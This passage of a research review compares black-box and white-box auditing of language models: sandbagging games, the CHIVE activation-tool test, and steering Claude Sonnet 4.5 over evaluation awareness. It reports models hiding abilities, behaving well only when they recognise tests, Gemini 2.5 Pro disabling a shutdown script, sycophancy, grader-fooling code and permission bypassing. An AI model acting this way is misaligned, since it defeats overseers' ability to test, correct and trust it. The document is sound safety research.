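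The red team trained the concealment into the models, and real sandbagging might be easier or harder to catch. A model that had to decide for itself when to underperform might reason about it in writing, where an auditor could read it. It might also resist the test by answering well whenever it recognized training and holding back elsewhere. Cedar and Oak recovered easily, but that may be true only of models like them. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that further training easily restored most earlier models with planted concealment, but their own newer test model partly resisted it.

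Even where the method works, an auditor may be unable to use it. The tests in the game had answers that a program could check, and Claude could supply correct solutions. Open-ended research may have no agreed correct answer, and if a model's hidden ability exceeds every expert's, there may be nobody who can write one. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them, can sometimes replace demonstrations, but the auditor must still recognize a good answer. Models that reason at length could also get worse if they imitate another model's style of reasoning. Outside testers often can't try any of this because developers don't always let them train the model.

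## Whether reading activations adds to reading the transcript

The agent in AuditBench and the auditors in the sandbagging game were looking for flaws that researchers had planted. Auditors of ordinary models more often start from a transcript in which the model did something odd and want to know why. Two recent tools that translate activations into English might help. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether an investigator who already has the transcript learns anything more from these tools.

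### Turning activations into text

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. The investigator copies activations from the model under study, inserts them into the oracle's computation and types a question. In an example from Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, an oracle can recover the secret word from a model that plays Taboo. Because the question can be about anything, the investigator doesn't have to train a new probe for each property. But the oracle, like any language model, can give a fluent answer that is only a guess. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an independent test, found the oracles difficult to use.

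A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two networks that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, V, receives an activation h and writes a description. The reconstructor, R, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the distance between

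h and R(V(h))

A description that leaves out most of what the activation contains gives the reconstructor too little information to rebuild it accurately. Gradients can't pass through sampled words, so the researchers use reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

This reward doesn't require descriptions to be true, so the two networks could learn a private code in which false sentences carry the right information. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5 7B. An NLA's verbalizer first learns from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking, and the researchers replaced those guesses with entirely implausible statements. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. NLAs were more robust when the guesses merely contained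 irrelevant material. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a description is correct, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their own case studies with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

### How CHIVE investigates a behavior

To test the tools, Karvonen and colleagues needed many odd behaviors whose causes they could check, so they built a four-step automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

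The model under study first answers several thousand prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

The second is to screen the 30 replies. Claude Opus 4.6 reads them and rates how unexpected the behavior in them is. If the behavior is unexpected enough and occurs in at least 30 percent of the replies, Opus writes a yes-or-no question that defines it. The question stays the same for the rest of the investigation.

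In the third step, an agent investigates by editing the prompt. It proposes a cause, changes the prompt to test it, and collects 30 new replies. Another model answers the fixed question about each reply to measure how often the behavior occurs before and after the edit. The agent runs about 10 to 15 of these experiments, including some meant to rule out rival explanations.

In the final verification step, independent judges, also language models, score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard investigations that average below 8 out of 10. The procedure costs about $1.90 per investigation in Opus fees and needs only queries to the model under study.

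One investigation began when a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that returns

floor(random × max) + min

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first term is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11. Gemma usually traced the steps correctly and then gave the range as 2 to 9.

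| Change to the prompt | Replies with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both parameters renamed, to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Both renamed, to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |

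The names "max" and "min" suggest the limits of a range, and Gemma's summary matched the names instead of the arithmetic. The rest of the script made no difference. The agent's written report is less reliable than the measurements. In it, the agent claims to have refuted the idea that Gemma avoided pointing out a bug in order to be helpful, even though asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues anticipate mistakes like this, so they use only the measured effects of the edits as correct answers, not the written explanations.

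### Predicting the effect of an edit

The researchers turned the experiments into claims, each stating that a particular edit would change a behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They labeled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the claims in between. This gap matters because a frequency near one half, estimated from 30 replies, has a standard error of about 9 points.

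After the researchers removed claims with vague causes, effects that didn't reproduce, or edits that changed several things at once, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a claim and gave the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline it had only the transcript and the claim, while in each other condition it could also call one tool up to five times. Depending on the condition, a call let it ask an activation oracle about a chosen passage, get NLA descriptions at up to 32 tokens, or get the most active sparse autoencoder (SAE) features at up to 32 tokens. The predictor could not edit the prompt or steer the model, because either would have amounted to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

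The score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers repeated the test with two other companies' models as predictors.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
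| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3 8B, and for all 4,433 claims about Gemma before filtering. Allowing ten calls, or 64 tokens per call, didn't help, and neither did leaving Claude Fable 5 to improve the instructions and settings overnight.

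Comparing each tool with a reader of the transcript guards against the elicitation confounder, in which a tool gets credit for something the text would have revealed anyway. The baseline was demanding because the reader, Opus 4.8, is far more capable than Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3 8B and may recognize the cause of a weaker model's mistake from the transcript alone. An auditor studying a model as capable as itself might learn less from the transcript and more from the tools. No one knows how high a perfect reader of activations could score, since the effect of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

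### Why the outputs lacked the causal link

In the random-number case, the NLA did help. According to the blog post by Karvonen and colleagues, the NLA described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max". This description contains both the parameter names and the misreading but doesn't connect them. The predictor inferred that the names had led to the misreading.

Karvonen and colleagues examined NLA outputs for 479 claims in which the edit did change the behavior, and found an explicit statement of the cause for only three, or 0.6 percent. Looking at every token in the transcript, instead of only those the predictor had selected, raised this to 1.2 percent. Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47 percent of the true claims, but also for 30 percent of the false ones. Most of the information in these clues was already in the transcript, and adding them to the predictor's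 own estimate improved the score by just 0.001.

The NLA's descriptions can also mislead by leaving out a clue. In one transcript, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor gave a lower probability (0.32, down from 0.56) that changing the default would matter. But changing the default eliminated the behavior. Across the test, the descriptions tended to make the predictor expect no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that mattered and rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that didn't.

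There is a plain reason why activations might not contain the link. The effect of an edit is the difference between two outputs,

s(x) − s(x′)

where x is the original prompt and x′ the edited one. Activations recorded on x belong to the computation of the first term. The second depends on how the weights would process a prompt that the model hasn't seen, and a description of one computation need not include that. Karvonen and colleagues consider this explanation, under which an investigator would need the weights or a traced circuit. They also consider that the link may be present in the activations but that current tools fail to bring it out, or that the predictors used the tools badly. Their experiments don't decide between these explanations.

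The same tools had helped auditors find planted behaviors. In the Taboo model, a word that appears nowhere in the conversation is active when the assistant's turn begins, so an auditor can look for a word that doesn't fit the conversation. The cause of a natural behavior, however, is usually a feature of the prompt, such as a parameter name. Finding that name in the activations is unsurprising, because the model has just read it.

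A model's access to its own activations did not improve its predictions either. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to predict how edits would change its behavior, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. An earlier experiment with the same two models found an advantage for self-prediction on a narrower task, so more training data might still reveal one here. Others have begun to train on such data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes running CHIVE on Qwen3.6 27B to collect several thousand edits.

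### Behaviors that nobody can check by resampling

Doing well on the CHIVE test has no direct use, because anyone who can query the model can make the edit and count the replies. Interpretability tools would be more valuable where this kind of check isn't possible. Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a proxy, arguing that a tool's failure to explain behaviors with simple, checkable causes is a bad sign for explaining harder ones.

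The tools may still work better on harder cases. Most of the behaviors CHIVE found were fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the behaviors studied in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, tend to be more sophisticated, such as writing code to fool a grader. That kind of deception may correspond to a clearer pattern in the activations than confusion over parameter names does. Investigators may also want to know what a model believed, regardless of whether the belief affected its behavior, and activations may be the only evidence of a belief the model never wrote down.

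Claims about what a model believes often imply a causal claim, though. Recent system cards, for example, report that a model saw its bypassing of permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permissions had it seen the bypass as illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal claims as only suggestive until an experiment tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They add that the timing of a reading matters, because a representation of deception recorded after the act may reflect the model's view of what it just did rather than an earlier intention.

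Karvonen and colleagues observe that most case studies in system cards also lack a transcript-only comparison, so readers can't tell how much the tool added to what the transcript already suggested. Their criticism is somewhat more credible because all of them were working at Anthropic or in its fellows program.

Defenders of NLAs could reply that the tools are meant to generate hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behavior. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The researchers described each behavior to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, both trained before the NLA paper appeared, and asked for five possible causes. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at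 least 6 of 10 attempts. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier, and someone would still have to work out which guess was right. But the tool outputs in CHIVE were of little help with that either.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known finding of this kind concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Anthropic investigated whether the model behaved well in safety tests because it recognized them as tests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind lists this work among the case studies that most influenced his view of the field.

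A reader could see part of the finding from the transcripts alone, without interpretability. Sonnet 4.5 often wrote in its replies that it suspected a test, and Anthropic's system card reported that it generally behaved unusually well after doing so. But the transcripts could not establish that the suspicion caused the good behavior, or reveal suspicion that the model did not write down.

To address the causal question, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with evaluation awareness from the model's activations while it ran. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, the measured rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0 to 8 percent. This is evidence that something the vector represents had kept the rate down, which the original transcripts couldn't have shown.

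This finding comes from steering, which CHIVE excluded because it tested only tools that read activations. CHIVE's negative result therefore doesn't count against the finding, and the finding isn't evidence that an activation oracle or an NLA can identify causes. Subtracting a vector may disturb more than the concept it is named for, just as steering toward honesty in AuditBench made models confess to faults they didn't have. Comparing the effect with that of unrelated vectors of the same size helps to rule this out. The 8 percent figure is the rate for an altered model in test scenarios, so it doesn't estimate how often the released model misbehaves in ordinary use.

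An investigator could try to answer the question without access to activations by making the scenarios more realistic and rerunning them. But this would change many details at once, any of which might affect the model's behavior. Intervening on activations had an advantage here because it left the text of the scenario unchanged.

### When models write down less of their reasoning

Transcripts may become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement Anthropic published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks toward work that could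 improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey writes that transcripts may become less informative, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. Such a monitor has an easier task than the predictor in CHIVE, because it can be useful if it flags a suspicious transcript for someone to investigate, even when it can't identify the cause.

A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it made a choice. When CHIVE ran on Qwen3 8B with reasoning turned on, one prompt asked the model to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 replies, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. After the agent moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 replies.

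Even so, the transcript-only predictor scored 0.87 when Qwen's reasoning was visible and 0.81 when Qwen answered without reasoning. The two tests used different claims, but the gap suggests that auditors will lose useful evidence if models stop writing out their reasoning. In CHIVE, the activation tools added nothing in either test, so they did not make up for the missing reasoning.

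## How the tally changes with the classification

Skeptics of interpretability can cite CHIVE, where tools that read activations added nothing beyond what the transcript showed, while defenders can cite a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where editing activations changed the result. Whether either case helps its side depends on which of at least three arguments the skeptic is making. One is that auditors rarely need a model's internals to find a problem. Another is that mechanistic analysis adds little to methods that take fewer resources, some of which also use internals. The third is that neither black-box nor white-box methods can reliably rule out deception.

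### Finding problems without internals

In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wrote in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that people who want to achieve a goal with interpretability would probably do better without it. If Google DeepMind ever announced that it had found deception in a GPT model, Segerie expected the discovery to have come from regular prompting.

Segerie argued that a feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous model or to one that merely recognizes guns. The abilities that matter, such as hacking, belong to the model as a whole, and ordinary tests measure them directly. Segerie also observed that researchers almost always begin an interpretability experiment by writing a set of prompts, so they need some idea of how to bring out a behavior before they look inside the model.

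In a later review of the post, Segerie still thought this argument was basically right but was less confident that it would stay right. Segerie withdrew the statement that auditing for deception with interpretability was "out of reach" and was surprised by how well simple probes had detected models with planted backdoors.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a problem that researchers solved without examining the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems when a message warned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to let the shutdown happen. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to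 the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. They had started with simple methods because white-box methods take a lot of resources to apply to the most advanced models, and they stopped there because the simple ones had worked.

The experiment supports the confusion explanation for Gemini, but not for every model that resists shutdown. When another research group, Palisade, gave OpenAI's Codex models the same clarification, some still occasionally resisted. The method also depended on reasoning that the researchers could read.

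Some defenders accept much of this argument as a description of the past. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, concedes that safety gains have come mostly from behavioral tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. Potts's example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI had to correct in 2025 after it became extremely sycophantic. As far as is publicly known, nobody used circuits or activations to find or fix the problem. Asked to assess a model with a livelihood at stake, Potts would pay for massive adversarial testing now and also invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. The expectation that they will fail is a forecast about harder cases, so past successes can't confirm or refute it.

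*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, grants three valid general reasons for doubt but disputes how much a defender has to prove. A blanket critique is a claim that interpretability would make no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of possible futures. A defender can answer it with plausible assumptions, without covering every exception. That seems fair in an argument about what to fund. But a plausible future benefit is not a result, so it doesn't add a success to the tally.

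### Mechanistic analysis against cheaper methods

Neel Nanda, who leads the team behind Google DeepMind's statement, is skeptical of trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, a goal his team has given up. The team now advises researchers to start with the simplest methods that might work, including prompting, prefilling, probes and steering, and to develop elaborate ones only when those fail. Probes and steering both need activations, so this advice is not an argument against white-box access.

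In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda contrasts years of ambitious reverse-engineering with the method that worked on Sonnet 4.5, subtracting the difference in activations between two prompts. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and found them good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than probes and steering when the researcher already knew which concept to look for. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda describes being won over by probes, a simple and boring technique that works.

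A success for probes therefore supports both white-box access and Nanda's doubts about resource-intensive analysis. Segerie had the same difficulty in 2023 and was unsure whether steering vectors counted as interpretability.

Potts replies that interpretability has improved models. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by using a new method of attributing decisions to parts of an image. The discovery of induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns, later helped researchers design new kinds of language model. These examples are evidence against the claim that analysis is useless, but they are about building better models, while an auditor wants to find flaws in an existing one.

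A reader of Google DeepMind's statement questioned the standard of comparison, objecting that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, so researchers who choose projects by foreseeable benefit may miss the most important discoveries. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* takes a middle position, that researchers should judge an explanation both by how well it explains the model and by what it enables people to do. A benchmark that scores only whether an auditor guessed a secret measures what an explanation enables people to do, so a correct account of a circuit could score zero if it didn't help the auditor guess the secret.

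### Ruling out deception

Nanda, who once saw interpretability as the reliable route, also argued in 2025 that neither it nor black-box testing is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against AI far more capable than people. A model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over, and researchers who find no sign of deception in the activations may have missed it because their tools capture only part of what a model computes. Google DeepMind's team writes that it once expected more rigor from white-box methods and no longer does.

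A model could also be disposed to seize power if it had the chance without thinking about doing so in any conversation an auditor examines, so there may be nothing for the auditor to find. Segerie quotes the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who compares a deceptive model to a factory cleaning robot that has made no plans for ending up in a jungle.

Nanda proposes combining methods that fail in different ways. Suppose behavioral tests miss 20 percent of deceptive models and a monitor of activations misses 30 percent. If the failures are independent, 6 percent of deceptive models escape both (0.2 × 0.3). If the monitor misses every model that the tests miss, adding it leaves the figure at 20 percent. A mediocre white-box tool can therefore be worth having if its mistakes differ from those of the tests. But even 6 percent is 60 times the 0.1 percent failure rate that Nanda suggests as a rough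 standard of high reliability.

### Three rules for sorting methods

A tally of black-box against white-box methods requires classifying each method as one or the other. There are three plausible rules for doing so.

Under the channel rule, a method is black-box if only tokens pass into and out of the model, and white-box otherwise. Cywiński and colleagues define black-box methods this way. Both Sheshadri and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues also class prefilling as black-box.

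Under the permission rule, a method is black-box if the model developer's ordinary customers are allowed to use it today. Under the claim rule, a method is white-box only if it explains the model's internal computation, regardless of what access it needs.

| Method | Minimum access | By channel | By permission, for closed models | By claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Probabilities of output tokens | White | Depends on the model | Black |
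| Prefilling | Control of the start of the reply | Black | Depends on the provider | Black |
| User persona sampling | Control of the turn markers | Black | White on ordinary chat interfaces | Black |
| Logit lens | One layer's activations, the final normalization and the output matrix | White | White | Black, without further tests |
| Occlusion | Queries | Black | Black | Black |
| Gradient saliency | Gradients with respect to the input | White | White | Black |
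| Data search | Text of the training data | No class, since it doesn't use the model | White | Black |
| Influence functions | Weights, gradients and training data | White | White | Black |
| Fine-tuning | A training service or the weights | Black through a service, white with the weights | Depends on whether the company sells it | Black |

Some entries depend on how an investigator uses the method. Occlusion needs only queries if the investigator counts sampled answers, but it also needs log-probabilities if the investigator measures small shifts in them. The channel rule classifies fine-tuning through a service as black-box because the customer sends and reads text, even though the weights change.

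When the nine methods are classified by claim, none is white-box. The logit lens comes closest, but it can't show by itself that later layers use the information it finds.

### Eight results under each rule

The next table shows whether black-box or white-box methods get credit for eight of the results described so far. Most of these experiments used open-weight models, which anyone may download and inspect. The permission rule, applied literally, would make nearly every method black-box on these models, so the permission column assumes a closed model whose customers send finished messages and receive only text.

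| Result | By channel | By permission | By claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling and persona sampling beat the logit lens and SAEs on two of three planted secrets | Black | White | Black |
| The logit lens doubled the auditor's success with the taboo word on standard prompts | White | White | Black |
| Gradients helped predict the decisions of Pando's models without true explanations | White | White | Black |
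| Activation differences revealed the topic of narrow fine-tuning | White | White | Black |
| Scaffolded text tools did best in AuditBench | Black | White | Black |
| Training on one solved problem restored abilities that sandbagging models had hidden | Depends on the access used | Depends on the service | Black |
| Activation tools added nothing to the transcript in CHIVE | Black | Black | Black |
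| Steering raised Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misbehavior | White | White | Black, arguably |

The same eight results give very different tallies depending on the classification rule. White-box methods lead four to three under the channel rule, with one result undecided. They lead six to one under the permission rule and lose eight to zero under the claim rule. These scores should not be used to decide anything, since the experiments differ greatly in size and realism and a different selection would give different totals.

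The result for scaffolded prefilling can support either side, depending on how the method is classified. In AuditBench, it did much better than ordinary chat. Only text passed in and out of the model, so a skeptic can fairly say that the agent did this without reading activations. But customers can't prefill replies from current Claude models, so the result is also evidence that outside auditors need more than ordinary access.

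The gradient results in *Pando* favor white-box access but not mechanistic explanation. Gradients helped an auditor identify the fields that mattered, but didn't show how the model combined them. When Zhong and colleagues say that gradients track "decision computation", they mean only that the scores depended on whether the model's rule used a field. Circuit tracing, which tries to follow a computation through the layers, gave no reliable benefit.

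That was the only one of the eight comparisons to include a tool of this kind, and the researchers had not adapted the tool to the fine-tuned models. The eight-to-nothing score under the claim rule therefore mostly reflects the absence of mechanistic explanations. In CHIVE, for example, Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a testable claim about behavior, not an account of the model's internal computation.

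In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the auditors had black-box access and could also read activations, but they still did badly. Being allowed to train one sandbagger helped them identify it. Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models, is therefore true but incomplete.

Some successes also depended partly on access to training data, which the black-to-white scale leaves out. Google DeepMind's statement points out that the teams in Marks and colleagues' 2025 auditing game had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate semantic search. Crediting those solutions to interpretability would overstate what the auditors learned from the model.

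Correcting a result changes the evidence itself, whichever classification rule is used, while relabeling it does not. For example, in an earlier draft of their secret-keeping study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the taboo models without any unrelated conversations, which left traces in the activations that made white-box methods unrealistically effective. They then added at least ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. They report in the revised abstract that techniques based on prefilling performed best in all settings.

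### How the rules hold up

The channel rule is stable. Prefilling is still black-box by channel, even though Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026. But the rule is a poor guide to what outside auditors can do. Cywiński and colleagues write that external auditors generally have only black-box access to models before release. Their definition of black-box includes prefilling and persona sampling, so a reader could wrongly conclude that those auditors can use both.

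The tally also depends on where the investigator draws the boundary. Suppose a developer ran an SAE on its own servers and sent an auditor written descriptions of the active features. Only text would reach the auditor, so if methods were classified by what the auditor receives, a skeptic could claim every white-box success as black-box. To prevent this, the classification has to depend on what was read from the network, so that descriptions of activations count as white-box however the auditor receives them.

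The permission rule describes a customer's situation well, but how it classifies a method can change with every product decision. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which tests a way of training models to report their own hidden objectives, set out to compare that method with prefilling. At the time, Anthropic accepted prefilled replies but did not offer fine-tuning through the same interface, and OpenAI did not accept them. On OpenAI's models, the paper used a weaker substitute, writing the assistant's earlier turns in the conversation. A few months later, Anthropic stopped accepting prefilled replies on its new models, so under this rule prefilling those models changed from a black-box method to a white-box one.

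Developers also sometimes agree to give outside auditors more access than customers, so the rule needs to specify whose permission counts and on what date. Otherwise, a skeptic can call a probe black-box by choosing an open-weight model, where anyone may read activations, and a defender can call prefilling white-box by choosing the most restrictive service.

The claim rule doesn't depend on interfaces, but it doesn't cover access, and it is the easiest to interpret in one's own favor. Skeptics can claim nearly every success by reading it so strictly that almost nothing counts as white-box, and defenders can do the same by reading it loosely. Potts complains that skeptics define interpretability too narrowly, and counts even informal, ad hoc analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability work. Yet Potts does not count finding the causes of GPT-4o's sycophancy as a success for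 interpretability, though it arguably is one under the broader definition, since people found them through what Potts calls free-form analysis.

Google DeepMind's statement avoids some of this confusion by separating whether a method uses internals from whether it aims at understanding. Mechanistic interpretability does both. Prefilling and reading a model's reasoning are "black-box interpretability", while the steering of Sonnet 4.5 used internals for a purpose other than understanding. The team says its work now includes anything that does either, but it proposes to judge every method by its results on a task and doesn't use this broad scope to define one side of a comparison. If it did, interpretability could never lose to prefilling, because prefilling would count as interpretability. The classification also relies on a method's aim, and a method that aims at understanding may fail to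 provide any.

### A rule for each argument

No rule passes every test, but the rules don't all have to serve the same purpose. The findings from prefilling the gender model don't depend on how the method is labeled. The label matters only when someone uses those findings to support a more general argument, and the appropriate rule depends on that argument.

The channel rule fits the argument that auditors rarely need internals to find a problem, because that argument is about whether text was enough. By that rule, AuditBench supports the skeptics and the activation differences count against them. *Pando* also shows a risk of relying on what a model says. When models had learned to give false reasons, auditors who used prefilling cited fields from the false rule 21.8 percent of the time, compared with the 15.2 percent expected by chance. Auditors who used gradients or other white-box tools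 showed no significant bias of this kind.

A regulator deciding whether ordinary customer accounts are enough for outside audits should use the permission rule instead. AuditBench counts as evidence for wider access under that rule. A skeptic who argues that auditors don't need special access because the best tools use only text switches rules mid-argument. A defender makes the reverse mistake by citing the value of special access as proof that auditors must read activations.

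The claim rule suits Nanda's argument that mechanistic analysis adds little to simpler methods, because Nanda compares explanations of a computation with everything simpler, including probes and gradients. Most of the eight results have no bearing on this argument, since no such explanation was tested. Circuit tracing's failure in *Pando* does count as evidence for it, though it is only one result.

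Whether black-box or white-box methods can rule out deception depends on how often each kind misses a deceptive model and whether they miss the same ones, not on how the methods are classified. To estimate this, researchers need many models with known flaws, some honest models for comparison, and a record of every miss and false alarm. The sandbagging game produced such a record but was far too small for these estimates.

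### Whether a gray category hides disagreement

A skeptic might say that a gray category only postpones these decisions. It can include log-probabilities, prefilling, the logit lens and fine-tuning, which have little in common. Log-probabilities give the auditor numbers, prefilling gives text, and fine-tuning changes the model. Each side could also classify results that weaken its case as gray and keep the ones that support it. Casper et al. and Charnock et al. already use "gray" for different sets of permissions, so two people may agree that auditors need gray-box access but disagree about whether auditors need to fine-tune the model.

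Counting gray-box wins as a third total would combine results that support different conclusions. But dropping the category wouldn't remove the disagreement, because researchers would still differ over whether to classify methods that use log-probabilities as black-box or white-box.

"Gray-box" is more useful as a description of an access agreement, provided it comes with a list of what the auditor can access. Charnock and colleagues include such a list, and a developer can accept or refuse each item. Without a list, the auditor may discover only after the work begins that the agreement covers log-probabilities but not activations.
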